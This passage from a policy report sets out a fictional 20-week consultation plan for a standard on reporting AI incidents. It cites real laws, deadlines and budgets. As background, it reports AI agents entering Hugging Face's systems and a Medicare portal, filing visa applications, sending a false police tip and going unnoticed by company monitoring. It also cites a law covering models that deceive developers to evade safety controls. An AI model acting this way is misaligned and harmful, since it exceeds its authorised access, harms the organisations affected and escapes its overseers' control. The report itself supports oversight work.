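The second argument has some support, because the centre didn't have much influence when it was further from the White House. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that the centre appeared to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government took the model offline, but that its evaluations seemed to have had little effect on the decision. An office nearer to the decision might do better. But if it can't publish, outsiders can't tell whether anyone used its evidence or changed it.

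An agency can log every contact with outsiders and still legally omit the conversation that settled a rule. In 1981 the D.C. Circuit held that EPA didn't have to record a meeting with President Carter and his staff about power plant pollution, as long as the evidence in the public file supported the final rule. The court thought presidents need some privacy to supervise their own officials.

The value of a consultation under these conditions depends on what people hoped to get from it. Those who took part to have a say in priorities lose the most. Published evidence, such as the replies to the centre's January 2026 request on agents, keeps much of its value because a state legislature or a European committee can use it even if the White House doesn't. Confidential evidence is worth much less if the decision-maker ignores it, since nobody else can use it. A laboratory should also ask which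 other officials will see its submission.

Before people answer, a body in this position should tell them who can overrule it and whether it needs permission to publish. It should release its summary of the evidence before it sends advice to anyone else. If the body can't promise that, a tenants' association with one part-time researcher would do better to publish its own evidence and send the body a copy.

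## A worked plan for a standard on reporting AI incidents

This invented example shows how the methods fit together. A private American standards body wants to know which safety failures a laboratory should report, to whom and how fast. It can't fine anyone and has no draft standard. It gives itself 20 weeks, starting on 11 January 2027, to learn whether a standard would help and what it should cover. The body, its participants and its costs are fictional, but the laws and incidents it starts from are real.

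### Existing and proposed time limits

The body begins by comparing two state laws and a bill in Congress. California's limits come from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the RAISE Act's limits in New York from Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and the bill's limits from Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

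| | California | New York | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Proposed |
| Usual limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 7 days, with later supplements |
| Limit for imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate limit for developers |
| Clock starts when the developer... | discovers the incident | concludes that one happened, or has good reason to believe so | discovers the activity |
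| Usual recipient | State emergency services office | State financial regulator | Department of Commerce |

The definition of an incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. In California, a loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers unauthorised access to a model's core files, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. An agent that enters a government database and injures nobody probably falls outside all of these, so its developer would have no reporting deadline.

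### How two affected organisations found out

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intrusion into its systems in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and the company was still checking whether customers' data was affected. According to Sibenco, an advisory firm, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. A report from OpenAI could have told Hugging Face who was behind the intrusion, but Hugging Face had already detected it.

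Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare, had to wait for someone to tell it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates in Australian time:

- 19 June: an OpenAI agent enters a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves some non-public data.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails the agency, reporting no evidence that the agent reached patient records.
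- 11 September: agency staff see the email.
- 15 September: they confirm that the portal has a weakness.

The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard nine days after the email.

OpenAI recorded the incident on 12 August, 54 days into the 83 days between the intrusion and the email. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied from that date, the email would have been due on 15 August, which would have cut the delay by 26 days to 57. The federal bill's limit would have expired on 19 August and California's on 27 August. Under all three, the report would have gone to an American authority, which would then have had to contact Australia.

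Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It was faster the next time. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the company told the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours, and that an executive credited the speed to real-time monitoring.

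A legal time limit doesn't guarantee prompt reporting. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. In 117 cases, the agency reported the breach at least 50 days after learning of it, although the law allows 30 days for assessing a breach.

### Weeks 1 to 3: the parties and the question paper

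The body can already identify some affected parties from these incidents. Besides Hugging Face and Services Australia, it can approach the US State Department and the Philadelphia police. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government site during testing, and that the company detected the false police tip about two months after its model had sent it. The body can also contact the people who run a German wiki. Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again* reports that two independent researchers found two months of activity there by OpenAI's agents, which the company's monitoring had missed.

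Official lists of whom to consult can easily leave out people like these. The federal bill would have the Department of Commerce consult developers, academics, cybersecurity experts and national security officials before setting reporting thresholds, but it doesn't list people harmed by incidents.

Some groups may distrust a private body that consults laboratories. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations asked for binding standards set by the government, because AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". The body can tell such groups that laboratories will supply evidence but have no vote, and that a voluntary standard doesn't prevent a law. Some may still decline to take part, and the body should record that they did.

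The question paper needs only a few pages to give the time limits and the two timelines, explain who will decide, and list what is still open. The word "reporting" suggests a solution, so the paper has to state that the body may conclude that better monitoring would be more useful, or decide against a standard.

The consultation paper should also avoid borrowing official terms too early. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions an attacker prompts, such as through prompt injection, count as instructed. That distinction helps engineers find the cause, but the owner of a damaged database has the same problem either way. A paper that asked only about control incidents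 would exclude attacker-prompted ones before anyone could say whether the standard should cover them.

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is considering mandatory reporting and has 120 days from 4 October to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. That period ends on 1 February, the day the open request begins, so the paper should warn people that a federal rule may settle part of the question.

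### Schedule and staff time

| Weeks | Work | Participants | Staff days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Find the parties; write and test the questions | 6 people who try out the questions | 36 |
| 4–9 | Open request and protected channel | About 300 written replies and 10 confidential submissions | 60 |
| 6–10 | Separate interviews | 8 developers, 6 researchers, 10 affected people or organisations | 24 |
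| 8–12 | Paid public panel, over two weekends | 24 people chosen by lot | 30 |
| 13–14 | One-day joint workshop | 12 developers, 4 researchers, 4 affected organisations | 16 |
| 15–18 | Summary of evidence | None | 54 |
| 19–20 | Corrections | Anyone who took part | 20 |
| **Total** | | | **240** |

The plan allows 60 days for the open request. Written replies take an hour each, for a total of 40 days of seven and a half hours. Confidential submissions take a day each, and questions from respondents take another ten days. Each interview takes a day.

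Three full-time staff have 300 working days in 20 weeks. The planned work takes 240, which leaves 60 for holidays, illness and surprises. The interviews start in week 6 so that staff can follow up early replies, and finish before the panel's second weekend, in week 12, so that its members can question the evidence then.

### Budget

The prices are assumptions, and a body in another city or country should replace them with its own.

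| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 people × 100 days × $700 | $210,000 |
| Panel members' pay | 24 people × 4 days × $250 | $24,000 |
| Panel travel, meals and childcare | 24 people × 4 days × $150 | $14,400 |
| Panel recruitment, rooms and facilitators | 4,000 letters × $2, plus 4 days × $4,000 | $24,000 |
| Payments to interviewees | 12 people × $200 | $2,400 |
| Workshop | 12 paid places × $1,000, plus $6,000 for the chair and room | $18,000 |
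| Lawyers | 60 hours × $500 | $30,000 |
| Protected channel | Secure storage and an independent party to combine figures | $30,000 |
| Translation and accessible formats | Fixed sum | $12,000 |
| **Subtotal** | | **$364,800** |
| Reserve | 10% | $36,480 |
| **Total** | | **$401,280** |

The 4,000 letters should produce about 100 volunteers for the panel, if people respond at the same 2.5% rate as in the Swiss assembly. Staff costs affect the total most, and a daily rate of $1,000 would add $90,000 before the reserve. Cancelling the panel to cut costs would save only $62,400, or 17% of the subtotal, and would remove the only participants chosen to resemble the public.

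### Six questions and the answers that matter

Everyone can read and answer all six questions, but staff direct each pair mainly to one group. Before sending out the questions, the body writes down which answers would lead to different standards. If it can't think of an answer that would change the standard, it drops the question.

The first pair is for developers:

> 1. Describe the most recent time one of your AI systems did something you didn't intend that affected, or could have affected, anyone outside your company. When did it happen, when and how did you find out, and whom did you tell?
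> 2. What did you know about that event one, three, seven and fifteen days after you found out? Which of your early conclusions turned out to be wrong?

If developers take weeks to notice an incident but then report it within hours, a shorter deadline will achieve little, and the standard should focus on monitoring and checking old logs. If they notice quickly but wait to report, a deadline makes more sense. Monitoring and checking logs could be expensive, and OpenAI's review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, so the standards body would need to find out what a smaller company could manage.

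The second question is about whether that deadline is the right length. If companies usually know by the third day whose systems an agent entered, the standard could require a short notice then and a fuller one later. If early notices often name the wrong organisation or give false reassurance, the standard should allow more time or limit the first notice to confirmed facts.

Some companies may reply that their lawyers held back the report for fear of lawsuits. Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A private standards body can't offer such protection, so it would have to refer that part of the problem to legislators.

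The next two questions are for researchers:

> 3. Have you ever found a failure in an AI system before its developer did? How did you find it, whom did you tell, and what happened next?
> 4. Have you used an account of an AI failure in your work? What did you learn from it, what was missing, and did it matter which company was involved?

If researchers found failures but had nowhere to report them, or got no response, the standard should require a monitored contact address. It could also count the reporting deadline from the arrival of an outsider's warning. If companies already respond well, the standards body can leave these requirements out. New York will let the public report suspected incidents to the state, which may be enough there.

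The fourth question is how to handle near misses, where something almost went wrong. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes formal reports to an authority from ongoing information sharing for learning and prevention. If researchers can learn from accounts of near misses without company names, the standard could route those accounts through an anonymous exchange with no deadline. If the accounts are useless without names and logs, requiring companies to write them would mostly create paperwork.

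The last pair is for affected people. The fifth question goes to those with direct experience and the sixth to the panel:

> 5. How did you learn that an AI system had affected you or your organisation? What could you have done if you had known sooner? What did the first message leave out?
> 6. In each of these six real events, an AI agent did something its developer didn't intend, but nobody was injured. Which would you want to hear about if they had involved your records, workplace or family? Who would you want to tell you, and what would you do with the information?

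The developer should tell affected people directly, at the same time as it tells any authority, if an earlier warning would have let them change passwords or stop the police from following a false tip. If they could have done nothing, a report to an authority may be enough. If most panel members want direct notice of events like these, that would be a reason to reject a definition of an incident limited to death and injury. If they would do nothing with the information, a yearly public summary might serve them better. A panel of 24 can give reasons for either choice, but it can't show how many people share them.

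### If a major laboratory declines to take part

OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A laboratory that supports such a duty could still refuse to answer a private body's questions, and it may also be promoting its own solution. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would have developers report major incidents to the Department of Commerce and would override some state laws on incident reporting.

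The body should ask the laboratory why it objects. If the laboratory has a sound objection to the confidentiality terms, the body can improve them for everyone. The body can also use the laboratory's published disclosures and interview outside evaluators and organisations that the laboratory's agents have affected.

Staff then check which findings the missing answer could change. If seven of the eight developers answered and six of them took longer to notice an incident than to report it, the eighth answer couldn't reverse that majority. If only four of the seven did, the eighth could produce a tie, and staff should disclose this in the summary.

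The body should keep its questions and schedule unchanged. It shouldn't offer the laboratory a private look at the summary in exchange for taking part, or treat the refusal as evidence of a hidden incident.

### If a serious incident happens in week 9

In week 9 the open request is about to close, the interviews are under way and the panel has met once. The body should extend the request by two weeks, to the end of week 11, and mark which replies arrived after the news. It should hold four extra interviews in week 12, once the basic facts are clearer, using four of its 60 spare days. People dealing with the emergency shouldn't have to answer a standards body in the first few days.

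Panel members will have seen the news. Before their second weekend discussion starts, staff give them a page of confirmed facts and ask them to answer question 6 again. The committee should know that these later answers came just after a frightening event, though a large change doesn't make them wrong.

The body doesn't change the six questions, because rewriting them around one incident would make earlier and later replies hard to compare. It also keeps the workshop agenda. If the new incident was a power cut, for example, the committee still needs to hear about false police tips and altered records.

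Someone might use the protected channel to describe an ongoing danger, which the body can't keep secret until week 15. Its confidentiality agreement therefore has to state from the start that the body will pass on an imminent threat to life to the emergency authorities, and explain how it will try to protect the source.

### If thousands of machine-written replies arrive

If 6,000 extra replies came in during week 8, reading them at an hour each would take 800 staff days. The body should group them by wording and argument, and read a random sample of 300 individually. Reading the sample at ten minutes per reply would take about seven staff days. If one reply in a hundred contains a first-hand account, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one. Staff can then search the rest for similar accounts and send a follow-up question to the people who wrote them.

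In its summary, the body should report the number of such replies separately from their arguments. It shouldn't close the email address, demand identity documents or reject a reply for sounding artificial. The interviews and the panel continue unchanged, since nobody can join either by sending more emails.

### Deciding whether to form a preliminary view

After the corrections in week 20, two committee members who took no part in the interviews each write one page, working separately and using only the published summary. They state which failures a laboratory should report, to whom and how fast, and give the evidence for each answer. The committee then compares the pages and looks for the reason for each difference.

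One member might choose three days and the other seven. If they differ because one cares more about early warning and the other about accuracy, more evidence probably won't settle it, and the committee can start weighing the two. If they differ because nobody knows how often early notices name the wrong organisation, the committee isn't ready to decide that point. It should spend another two weeks asking the developers for that number, or record that they don't have it.

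Staff also need to check the answers on which the two members agree. They remove each company's or group's evidence in turn and ask whether the answer would still stand. If only one laboratory's account supports a seven-day limit, the committee needs a second source before it adopts the limit as its view. The committee is ready to publish a preliminary view once no main answer depends on a single participant and the remaining disagreements are about priorities, or about facts that nobody can supply in a reasonable time. If the view is that no standard is needed, the body should still publish it for comment.
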